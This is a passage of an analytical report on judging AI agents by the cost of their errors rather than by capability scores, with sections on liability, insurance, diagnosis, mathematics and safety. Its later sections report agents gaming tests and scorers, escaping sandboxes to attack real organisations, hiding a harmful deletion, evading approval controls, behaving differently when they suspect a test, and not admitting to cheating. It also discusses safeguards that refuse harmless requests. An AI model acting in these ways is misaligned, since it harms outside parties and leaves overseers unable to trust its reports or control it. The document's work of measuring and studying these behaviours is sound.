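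A reasonable case for this arrangement is that the customer decides what the agent can do, and so can often prevent a loss more cheaply than the vendor can. A company that gives an agent permission to delete its only copy of a database could have made a backup for a few dollars. If vendors had to cover such losses, careful customers would pay higher prices to subsidize careless ones.

The argument is weaker for flaws in the model itself. Suppose a flaw costs each of 1,000 customers $500 a year, and the vendor could fix it for $100,000. The fix would save customers $500,000 in the first year, but if the vendor pays for none of their losses, its main reason to fix the flaw is fear of losing business. Customers can pressure a vendor only if they can compare how much damage different agents do, and capability scores do not help with that comparison.

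Consumers can also end up with the loss. Hong (2026) reports in *You don't want rogue agents* that JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts, citing security risks. According to ActuIA, the bank has warned customers that they will bear any losses if they give an agent their login details. The EU directive would not help a European customer in that position, because it does not cover lost money.

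A contract between a vendor and its customer does not bind third parties who are harmed. Under the directive, no contract term can take away a victim's right to compensation. The companies involved can still agree on how to split the cost among themselves.

### Will insurance cover an agent's mistakes?

Insurers are increasingly excluding AI errors from their policies, though many companies may assume that their existing insurance covers such errors. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through two common kinds of business insurance: general liability, which covers injury and property damage to others, and professional liability, which covers mistakes in a company's services. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

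Most insurance policies do not mention AI, according to a think tank's report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A company with such a policy may have coverage but could have to fight for it. Cyber insurers, for example, spent years defining what counts as a hack, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). An agent that destroys data using access its owner gave it may not fit that definition, because nobody broke in.

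Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects that AI exclusions will also cause disputes over what they cover, now that companies use AI for everything from drafting marketing to screening job applicants. If an employee asks a chatbot to improve an advertisement and a competitor sues over one sentence, the insurer and the company may disagree about whether the claim arose from AI.

Insurers have two good reasons to be cautious. One is that they have little loss history. To break even, an insurer has to charge at least

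premium = chance of a claim × average claim + running costs

Suppose an insurer has covered 100 companies' agents for three years without a large claim. The chance of one could still be as high as 1% per company per year, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a large claim costs $5 million, the expected cost per company could be between almost nothing and $50,000 a year. The insurer may go bankrupt if it charges too little, but it will have few customers if it charges for the worst case. Car insurers, by contrast, can draw on millions of crash claims, even when they assess self-driving cars.

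The other reason is that many companies use the same few models, so a single flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. If 10,000 insured companies each have a 1% chance of a claim in a year, the insurer expects 100 claims. If the claims are independent, the actual number will typically differ from 100 by about 10. With a correlation of just 0.05 between claims, it will typically differ by more than 200. The insurer then has to hold far more money in reserve, even though the average company is no riskier.

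Some companies have begun to sell insurance for AI errors. They have little loss history, so they rely on testing and monitoring. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through the insurance market Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a model first and covers losses if the model later performs worse than expected. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The customer would still be responsible for errors within the 5% error rate that both sides expected.

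Another approach is to control what the agent does. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10 million and plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Such an insurer would gain from every error it prevented and see the near misses that rarely appear in public reports.

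These policies could eventually put a market price on error cost. If insurers charged $2,000 a year to cover one agent and $20,000 to cover another doing the same work, the difference would give buyers information about error cost that no benchmark provides. The market has not reached that point. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company sells evidence to help insurers price AI risk, so she has an interest in saying this, but the spread of exclusions is consistent with her account.

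### Would stricter liability help?

The argument for stricter liability is that companies will take more care, and use agents more selectively, if they have to pay for all the harm their agents cause. Liability also lets companies choose their own precautions, and they usually know their systems better than a regulator does.

US and European politicians have made versions of this argument since AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026. Several US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In the European Parliament, Socialists and Greens have called for a new AI liability law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to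 cover testing and development. That would fill a gap, because the Product Liability Directive applies only to products that have reached the market or entered service, and some of the break-ins happened during tests.

Opponents such as Arba Kokalari, a center-right member of the European Parliament, argue that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook, though parts of it are not yet in force. The Act mostly requires companies to take precautions and does not give victims a right to compensation, so it cannot fully replace liability.

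A better objection is that stricter liability for AI alone could lead companies to choose a more harmful alternative. Suppose clerks' mistakes do $50 of harm to other people per task, but their employer is liable only for the fifth of it that results from negligence, so it pays $10. An agent would do $30 of harm per task, and under strict liability the employer would pay all of it. If the clerks and the agent otherwise cost the same, the employer saves $20 per task by keeping the clerks, even though they do $20 more harm. Applying the same rule to people and agents would avoid this problem.

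Stricter liability can also discourage useful products. Companies rarely capture all the benefits of what they sell, so if they have to pay for all the harm, they may offer too little. Research on other industries suggests that the effect on innovation depends on the size of the liability. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that American manufacturers facing low or moderate liability costs tended to innovate more as those costs rose, while very high costs tended to reduce innovation.

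The market for medical implants is a closer parallel to AI. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied the effect of lawsuits over faulty implants that threatened plastics suppliers around 1990. The suppliers earned little from implants compared with what they stood to lose, and some stopped selling to implant makers. Innovation in implants fell sharply, even though innovation in plastics did not. An AI developer that sells a general-purpose model to hospitals for a few cents per query could similarly decide to stop selling to them. But an AI developer has much more influence over how its model behaves than a plastics supplier has over the design of an implant.

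Liability also works poorly against companies that cannot pay. A start-up with $1 million in assets can lose only $1 million, so a potential $50 million judgment deters it no more than a $1 million one would. Requiring companies to carry insurance could solve this, because insurers would charge more for dangerous agents. But if insurers refused to sell the coverage at a reasonable price, the requirement would effectively ban many agents.

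The case for stricter liability is strongest for serious harm to people who have no dealings with the company. A business that buys an agent can negotiate the contract, limit the agent's permissions or choose another vendor. A patient whose records an agent leaks can do none of this, and the company will have too little reason to prevent such leaks unless it expects to pay for them.

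## Why might capability still be the better measure?

When an AI agent becomes more capable, it usually makes fewer mistakes on the work it could already do. But a company may not see this in its records if it also starts giving the agent harder work. Suppose an old agent fails on 5% of simple invoices and 40% of complicated ones, so the company gives it only the simple ones. A new agent fails on 1% of simple invoices and 9% of complicated ones, and the company gives it equal numbers of each. The recorded failure rate is 5% for both agents, even though the new one fails less than a quarter as often on either kind of invoice.

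Error cost can even rise when a more capable agent takes on harder work. If a mistake costs $100 on a simple invoice and $2,000 on a complicated one, the average error cost goes from $5 per invoice to $90.50. The company does lose that money, and it should compare the loss with what it gains from having the agent do complicated invoices. But the higher error cost doesn't mean the new agent is worse.

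A fair comparison keeps the tasks the same. On simple invoices alone, the new agent's error cost is $1 per invoice, down from $5. The shift to harder work is therefore a good reason to distrust trends in a company's own error records, but it doesn't justify preferring capability to error cost when testers can measure both on a fixed set of tasks.

### Does capability bring reliability with it?

Microsoft's research on medical diagnosis shows how much errors can fall on a fixed set of cases. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals each finding only when asked. The system can commit to a diagnosis only once.

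The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026, along with Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 36% with access to textbooks and online references, and on 22% without it. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

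*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, compared AI models of different ability on the same 304 cases. GPT-4o diagnosed 49% of them correctly and the more capable o3 diagnosed 79%, so o3 made fewer than half as many errors. It also ordered more tests, at an average cost of $7,850 per case, compared with $2,745 for GPT-4o. Some weaker models spent less because they considered too few possible illnesses and never ordered the tests that would have identified the right one.

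In MAI-DxO, better reasoning reduced both errors and cost. The system has a model play a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and another who objects to wasteful tests. With o3 as the model, one version was right 80% of the time at a cost of about $2,400 per case.

These results are strong evidence that more capable systems make fewer errors on hard diagnoses, but weaker evidence about the harm from the errors that remain. Nori and colleagues graded each diagnosis from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as correct, so a 3 and a 1 lower the accuracy score equally. Yet a diagnosis graded 3 might name the right type of disease but get an important detail wrong, while one graded 1 would probably lead to harmful care.

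None of the journal's patients were healthy, so the researchers could not measure false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a rare illness. A system that recognizes it 83% of the time will find about eight of them, but it will also raise about 50 false alarms if it wrongly diagnoses 5% of the healthy patients. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft and a Boston hospital will next test how well the system triages patients in emergency waiting rooms. Many people there have minor complaints, so that test could reveal more about false alarms.

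A correct final answer can also hide earlier mistakes. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study that tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standardized cases. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they were poor at listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor who relied on such a list early in a case might fail to test for the right illness.

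Agents' harmful errors have tended to fall as their success rates have risen, but not consistently. Reliability has lagged behind success rates, and in the simulated business requests described earlier, GPT-5.4 made far more wrong changes than Claude Opus 5 despite a similar success rate. Capability is a good substitute for error cost when most failures do about the same amount of harm, but not when a few kinds of failure cause most of it.

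### When is one success enough?

Some work pays by its best result. A mathematician who tries 50 approaches to a problem needs only one of them to work, and the other 49 cost little more than time. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Therefore,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

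An agent that succeeds on only 5% of tries has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 tries and a 92% chance in 50. Someone still has to recognize the success, so repeated tries are useful only when there is a reliable way to check the results.

When the check is reliable and failures are harmless, *K*, the average cost of a failure in the delegation formula, is zero. The break-even success rate is then (*c* + *v*) / *V*, the cost of running and checking one try divided by the value of a success. If a solution is worth $100,000 and each try costs $100 to run and check, an agent breaks even by succeeding once in a thousand tries, or 0.1% of the time. The break-even rate was 92% in the earlier example, where a missed error cost $5,000.

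Mathematics fits this description unusually well, because a proof checker can confirm a proof and a failed attempt harms nobody. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. In November this year, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

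The largest single batch of results came from OpenAI in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced 372 results, of which about 63% were full solutions. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) adds that nearly all of them came from a single agent with a single prompt.

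A success rate of 9% hardly matters here, though it would look poor on most benchmarks. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole effort cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result including failures.

Some of the results contained errors, and OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others. A withdrawn proof mostly wastes its readers' time, unless other work depends on it. For example, the release included a solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. That solution relies on two other results from the same release, so a mistake in either could invalidate it. Such mistakes are much less likely in the roughly 42% of results that came with a complete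 proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The value of the successes is harder to judge. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but has no doubt that some of the ideas would be useful once mathematicians understood them.

When a failed attempt does little harm, an AI system can also try things that people would not. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, few mathematicians would have pursued such a long, tedious approach without some sign that it would work. OpenAI verified the first proof before it measured how often its models could solve the problem. That success rate affects what another solution would cost,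 but the first proof was enough to settle the conjecture.

Looking for flaws in a security system is similar. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview found with one researcher. HAWK is a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and experts had reviewed it for two years. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength would take 2^64 steps instead of 2^128, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

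The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. Even if 19 similar searches had found nothing, the $2 million total would probably be small compared with the cost of replacing a flawed standard after companies had adopted it. An average error rate across all 20 searches would not show the value of the one that succeeded.

Famous successes can give a misleading picture of capability. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", so nobody can calculate a success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, addresses this by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. It gave five AI models one attempt each at 68 unsolved problems selected from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a limit of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other models solved none. Including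 its failed attempts, GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost at most about $10,200 each.

### When do repeated tries stop working?

Repeated tries help less when an agent can never solve some of the problems. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of tries at half the problems and never succeeds at the rest. Its average success rate is 5%, but 50 tries at each problem will solve just under half of them. If it had a 5% chance on every problem, 50 tries at each would solve about 92%. METR's data suggest that success rates are often uneven in this way, since an agent's attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail.

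A slightly unreliable check can also ruin the method, and the check has to be more reliable when the agent succeeds less often. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the agent is right on 5% of tries, about 16% of the answers that pass will be wrong. If it is right on one try in a thousand, about 91% will be wrong.

More tries also give an agent more chances to find a flaw in the check. For example, an agent could redefine a term in a conjecture so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. To guard against this risk, Adamczewski and Bloom's checker compares every definition with a trusted copy and reruns the proof in a separate environment, but few companies have a check this strict for a marketing plan.

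The diagnostic study shows that repeated attempts help much less when nobody can check the answer. One version of MAI-DxO ran several panels of simulated doctors on each case and had a further panel choose the final diagnosis. This version was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 81.9% for a single panel, and its tests cost $7,184 per case instead of $4,735. If the panels' errors had been independent and the final panel could always recognize a correct diagnosis, two panels would have been enough to reach about 97% accuracy.

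Failed tries also have to be harmless. Suppose an agent works on a live system and succeeds on 5% of tries, and each failure has a 1% chance of causing $100,000 in damage. It will fail an average of 19 times before it succeeds, so the expected damage is $19,000 per success. If each try costs $10 to run and check, each success costs an average of $200 without the damage and $19,200 with it.

A company can often avoid that damage by having the agent make its attempts on a copy of the system. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that agents could explore different strategies during development but follow a consistent plan once in use. They also note that consistency is sometimes undesirable, since a writing assistant that always produced the same story would do its job badly.

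Some tasks allow only one attempt. A surgeon, for example, cannot perform the same operation 50 times and keep the best result. For such tasks, the chance of success on the first try and the consequences of failure matter more than the best result an agent could achieve in 50 tries.

### Can a developer measure the cost of an error?

A developer can measure a model's success rate before anyone uses it, but the cost of its mistakes depends on the user. The table shows two hypothetical models that each do 1,000 tasks. A formatting mistake costs a publisher $50 and a wholesaler $1. A wrong payment costs the publisher $100 and the wholesaler $5,000.

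| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting mistakes | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong payments | 1 | 3 |
| Success rate | 95.9% | 98.7% |
| Error cost for the publisher | $2,100 | $800 |
| Error cost for the wholesaler | $5,040 | $15,010 |

Model Y is better for the publisher and model X for the wholesaler, so no single figure for error cost could be right for both. The success rate is the same whoever uses the model, but a wholesaler who relied on it would choose the wrong model. The developer could help both by publishing how often each kind of mistake occurs and letting each apply its own costs.

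Even the costs in the diagnostic study depend on where a patient lives, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. They took the price of each test from the 2023 price list of a large US health system. The figures are still useful for comparing diagnostic systems, because the same prices apply to all of them. But they cover only tests and visits, not the harm from a wrong diagnosis, which would be much harder to price.

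Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies test agents on their own data and in their own circumstances. A bank can afford to do this, but a small shop probably can't, so it may have to rely on public scores. This gives capability a practical advantage as a measure, though capability scores also depend on how the test is set up. In the Erdős benchmark, for example, a model could find a correct argument but score nothing because it failed to write the proof in Lean.

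### Does counting errors reward doing little?

An idle agent makes no errors, so a developer who tried only to minimize errors might produce an agent too cautious to be much use. Measuring errors per unit of work helps. Rabanser and colleagues mention that aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Grounding its planes doesn't bring an airline closer to that target. But the airline could still improve its rate by flying only in good weather, just as an agent could by accepting only easy tasks.

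Refusing work can also move errors to someone else. Suppose a diagnostic system attempts 100 hard cases and gets 83 right, the rate in Microsoft's study. A more cautious version attempts only the 50 that look easiest, gets 48 right and passes the others to general physicians. If the physicians are right 36% of the time, they correctly diagnose 18 of those 50. The system's own errors fall from 17 to 2, but total wrong diagnoses double from 17 to 34.

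The result depends on who takes over the cases that the system declines. If the cautious version passed them to a team of specialists who were right 90% of the time, 93 of the 100 patients would get a correct diagnosis, ten more than if the system had attempted every case. Microsoft's study did not include specialist teams, so it cannot show which result is more likely in a well-staffed hospital. In a remote clinic with one general physician, a system that attempts every case could easily be safer.

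## Does reducing costly errors make AI safer?

An AI agent can do harm by making an honest mistake, by breaking a rule in pursuit of its task or some other goal, or by competently helping someone who means harm. Reducing error cost limits the harm from honest mistakes. It helps somewhat with rule-breaking and hardly at all with misuse.

If the agent that pays a company's suppliers misreads an invoice and pays ten times too much, the company's accounts will show the loss. If it splits a payment in two to avoid needing approval, the supplier still gets the right amount and the company loses nothing, so the agent's error cost is unchanged even though it has evaded a control. If a fraudster uses the same model to write convincing false invoices, the model has made no error.

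### When the harm comes from success

Greater reliability can make misuse worse. An agent that makes fewer mistakes per step is more likely to finish a long task, including a cyberattack on a hospital.

Many abilities are equally useful for defense and attack. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in a test by Anthropic. A software company could use that ability to fix flaws, and a criminal could use it to exploit them. Anthropic therefore offers the model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organizations have to apply for Mythos.

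To decide what safeguards a model needs, developers have to know what harm people could do with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was above the lower threshold and below the higher one, a judgment it could not have made from a record of the model's mistakes in office work.

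These tests still require a lot of judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the higher threshold but complains that Anthropic has not clearly said what result would cross it.

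Outside groups test for other dangerous abilities. METR (2026) examined whether Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research, which might make AI development too fast for safety work to keep up. METR found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate that research.

Safeguards against misuse can also increase error cost, because they sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, including some harmless ones. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, the change helps honest customers without making misuse easier. But a developer who measured only customers' error costs would see the same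 gain from weakening the safeguards.

A model that helps more readily can also be more dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it has in normal use. Of the models compared, it helped most often with security tasks that were harmless or had both good and bad uses, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

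### How often do agents break rules?

Rule-breaking is easier to count than misuse, because testers can give an agent a task with a tempting shortcut and see whether it takes it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. Gray Swan tested each model on 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeated every variant five times.

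| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

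A low rate of costly errors does not guarantee a low rate of cheating. In the simulated business requests described earlier, Claude Opus 5 made a wrong change in 0.7% of attempts, the lowest rate of the models compared, but it cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs. A company that had seen only the error rate would have had little warning of the cheating. The two figures are compatible because the scenarios are different and Gray Swan designed its own to reveal cheating.

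It can be hard to tell an error from a violation. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The agent may have misjudged whether anyone needed the file, or it may have ignored evidence that someone did. Error cost includes the loss of the file in either case, but a better way of checking which files are in use would prevent only the misjudgment.

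AISI found that every model it tested for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. It counted an action as cheating if it was a shortcut to the goal that broke the task's rules or went outside its scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI thinks that training methods substantially affect how much a model cheats and that capability alone does not explain it.

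Cheating could do more harm over time even if its rate stays constant. CyberScoop points out that more proficient models may find more effective ways to cheat. If an agent and its successor both break rules in 10% of runs, but each violation by the successor does ten times the damage, the expected harm rises tenfold.

Cheating also distorts capability scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when told not to. Telling an agent the rules is clearly worthwhile, but a company can't rely on it to prevent cheating.

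Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. According to Pogorelec, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released five months before Mythos 5.2. This is a large improvement if the models behave the same way in real use.

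### Do models behave differently when they suspect a test?

A model that recognizes a test and behaves better because of it will look safer than it is. If it never breaks a rule in the tests it recognizes, then

measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognized)

Suppose a model breaks rules in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognizes that it is being tested. If it recognizes half of its tests, testers will measure a rate of 5%. If its successor behaves the same in real use but recognizes 90% of its tests, they will measure 1%, and the new model will seem five times safer.

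Mythos 5.2 says more often than other recent Claude models that it suspects it is being tested, and Anthropic says this makes the model's real behavior harder to predict. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This does not mean that the model acted on that possibility.

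cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure that comes closer to action. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internal workings during simulated conversations and tasks. A second model then judged whether treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice. The share of cases where it apparently had was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, nobody can correct the measured rates.

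Suspecting a test can even make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model can also misunderstand a test. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what one test by Apollo, an AI evaluation group, was measuring. In about 70% of the samples where it tried this, it was completely wrong, so its strategy did not suit the test.

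Training against cheating can create a similar problem. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model penalized whenever a monitor catches it cheating may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The measured rate of cheating would then fall faster than the actual rate. The paper proposes confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate part of the model, then removing that part after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this also prevented some cheating that the monitors could not detect.

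Evaluators need good ways to detect cheating because they cannot rely on models to report it. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, suggests building known shortcuts into the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This removes the need for a human or AI judge, either of which can be unreliable, but it cannot detect shortcuts that nobody planted.

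### What has happened outside the laboratory?

Some rule-breaking has affected people outside the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

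More cases emerged in August. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organizations during AISI's tests. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes disclosures that AISI and OpenAI made on the same day. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website.

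In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and both judgments are reasonable. The breach was a small loss when measured by error cost, perhaps smaller than an ordinary billing mistake. It was much more serious as a warning, because an agent that enters a government health system without permission could do far more damage another time, and three months is a long time for the government not to know.

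OpenAI has since shelved a model over this kind of behavior. GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October, fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. A company that judged the model only by the tasks it completed might well have released it.

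OpenAI's later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. This is consistent with the delay having been useful, but OpenAI and Gray Swan used different tests, so the results do not show how much safer the later model is.

### What does an average hide?

Most of these incidents did limited damage, so their average cost says little about the worst that could happen. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick offered a better way to describe such risks in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They defined risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*, with a probability, *p*, and a consequence, *x*. The risk is the whole set:

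risk = {(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence, because this treats a frequent small loss as equal to a rare enormous one. Error cost has the same weakness, as does the safety score in Rabanser and colleagues' reliability study.

Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a year, and only two things can go wrong.

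| Scenario | Chance per task | Loss | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | 2% | $20 | $0.40 |
| Destruction of all customer data | One in a million | $2 million | $2.00 |

The one-in-a-million loss accounts for 83% of the expected error cost, but the company will probably never experience it. Although the expected loss is $24,000 a year, the company will lose about $4,000 in a typical year and an extra $2 million about once a century.

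Reducing ordinary errors could hide an increase in risk. Suppose an update halves ordinary errors but raises the chance of losing the data to 1.5 in a million. The company's records will probably show error cost falling from 40 to 20 cents per task, while the true cost rises from $2.40 to $3.20.

The company could not discover this from its own experience. To be 95% confident that the chance of losing the data was below one in a million, it would need about 3 million tasks without such a loss, which would take 300 years. But if the developer's customers together gave its agents a million similar tasks a day, about one customer a day would lose its data. If customers reported these losses, the risk could be obvious to the developer even though it was too rare for any single customer to notice.

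User reports suggest that severe incidents could easily account for most of the total cost of AI errors. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI model rated 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If minor incidents cost $100 on average, significant ones $5,000 and severe ones $100,000, severe incidents would cause about 79% of the total loss. Those costs are hypothetical, nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about serious failures than trivial ones. Even so, the share of severe incidents would have to be far lower before anyone could safely ignore them.

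There are no past losses to average for a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an AI system helping someone start a pandemic or people permanently losing control of an advanced system. Kaplan and Garrick suggested including a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of.

Analysts have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe from the steps that could lead to it. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, a 10% chance that it would then get an opportunity to pursue that goal, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If each of the three estimates is three times too low, the true chance is 27 times higher, or about one in 370.

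Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses similar reasoning but mostly expresses its conclusions in words, such as "very unlikely". It considers whether Anthropic's models could have strong hidden capabilities, whether they might have harmful tendencies that tests have missed, and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It lists as a limitation that models might recognize tests without evaluators noticing. After the summer's security incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It could do so without a catastrophic loss because the incidents were evidence about some of the steps that could lead to one.

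Researchers can also test some of those steps directly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes tests of whether agents try to copy themselves in simulated escape scenarios. Such tests can show whether a model is able and inclined to do something that a catastrophe would require, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

### Could fewer errors lead to more harm?

Total harm can rise even as an agent becomes more reliable if people respond by giving it more work and checking it less.

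| | Old agent | New agent, same use | New agent, more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
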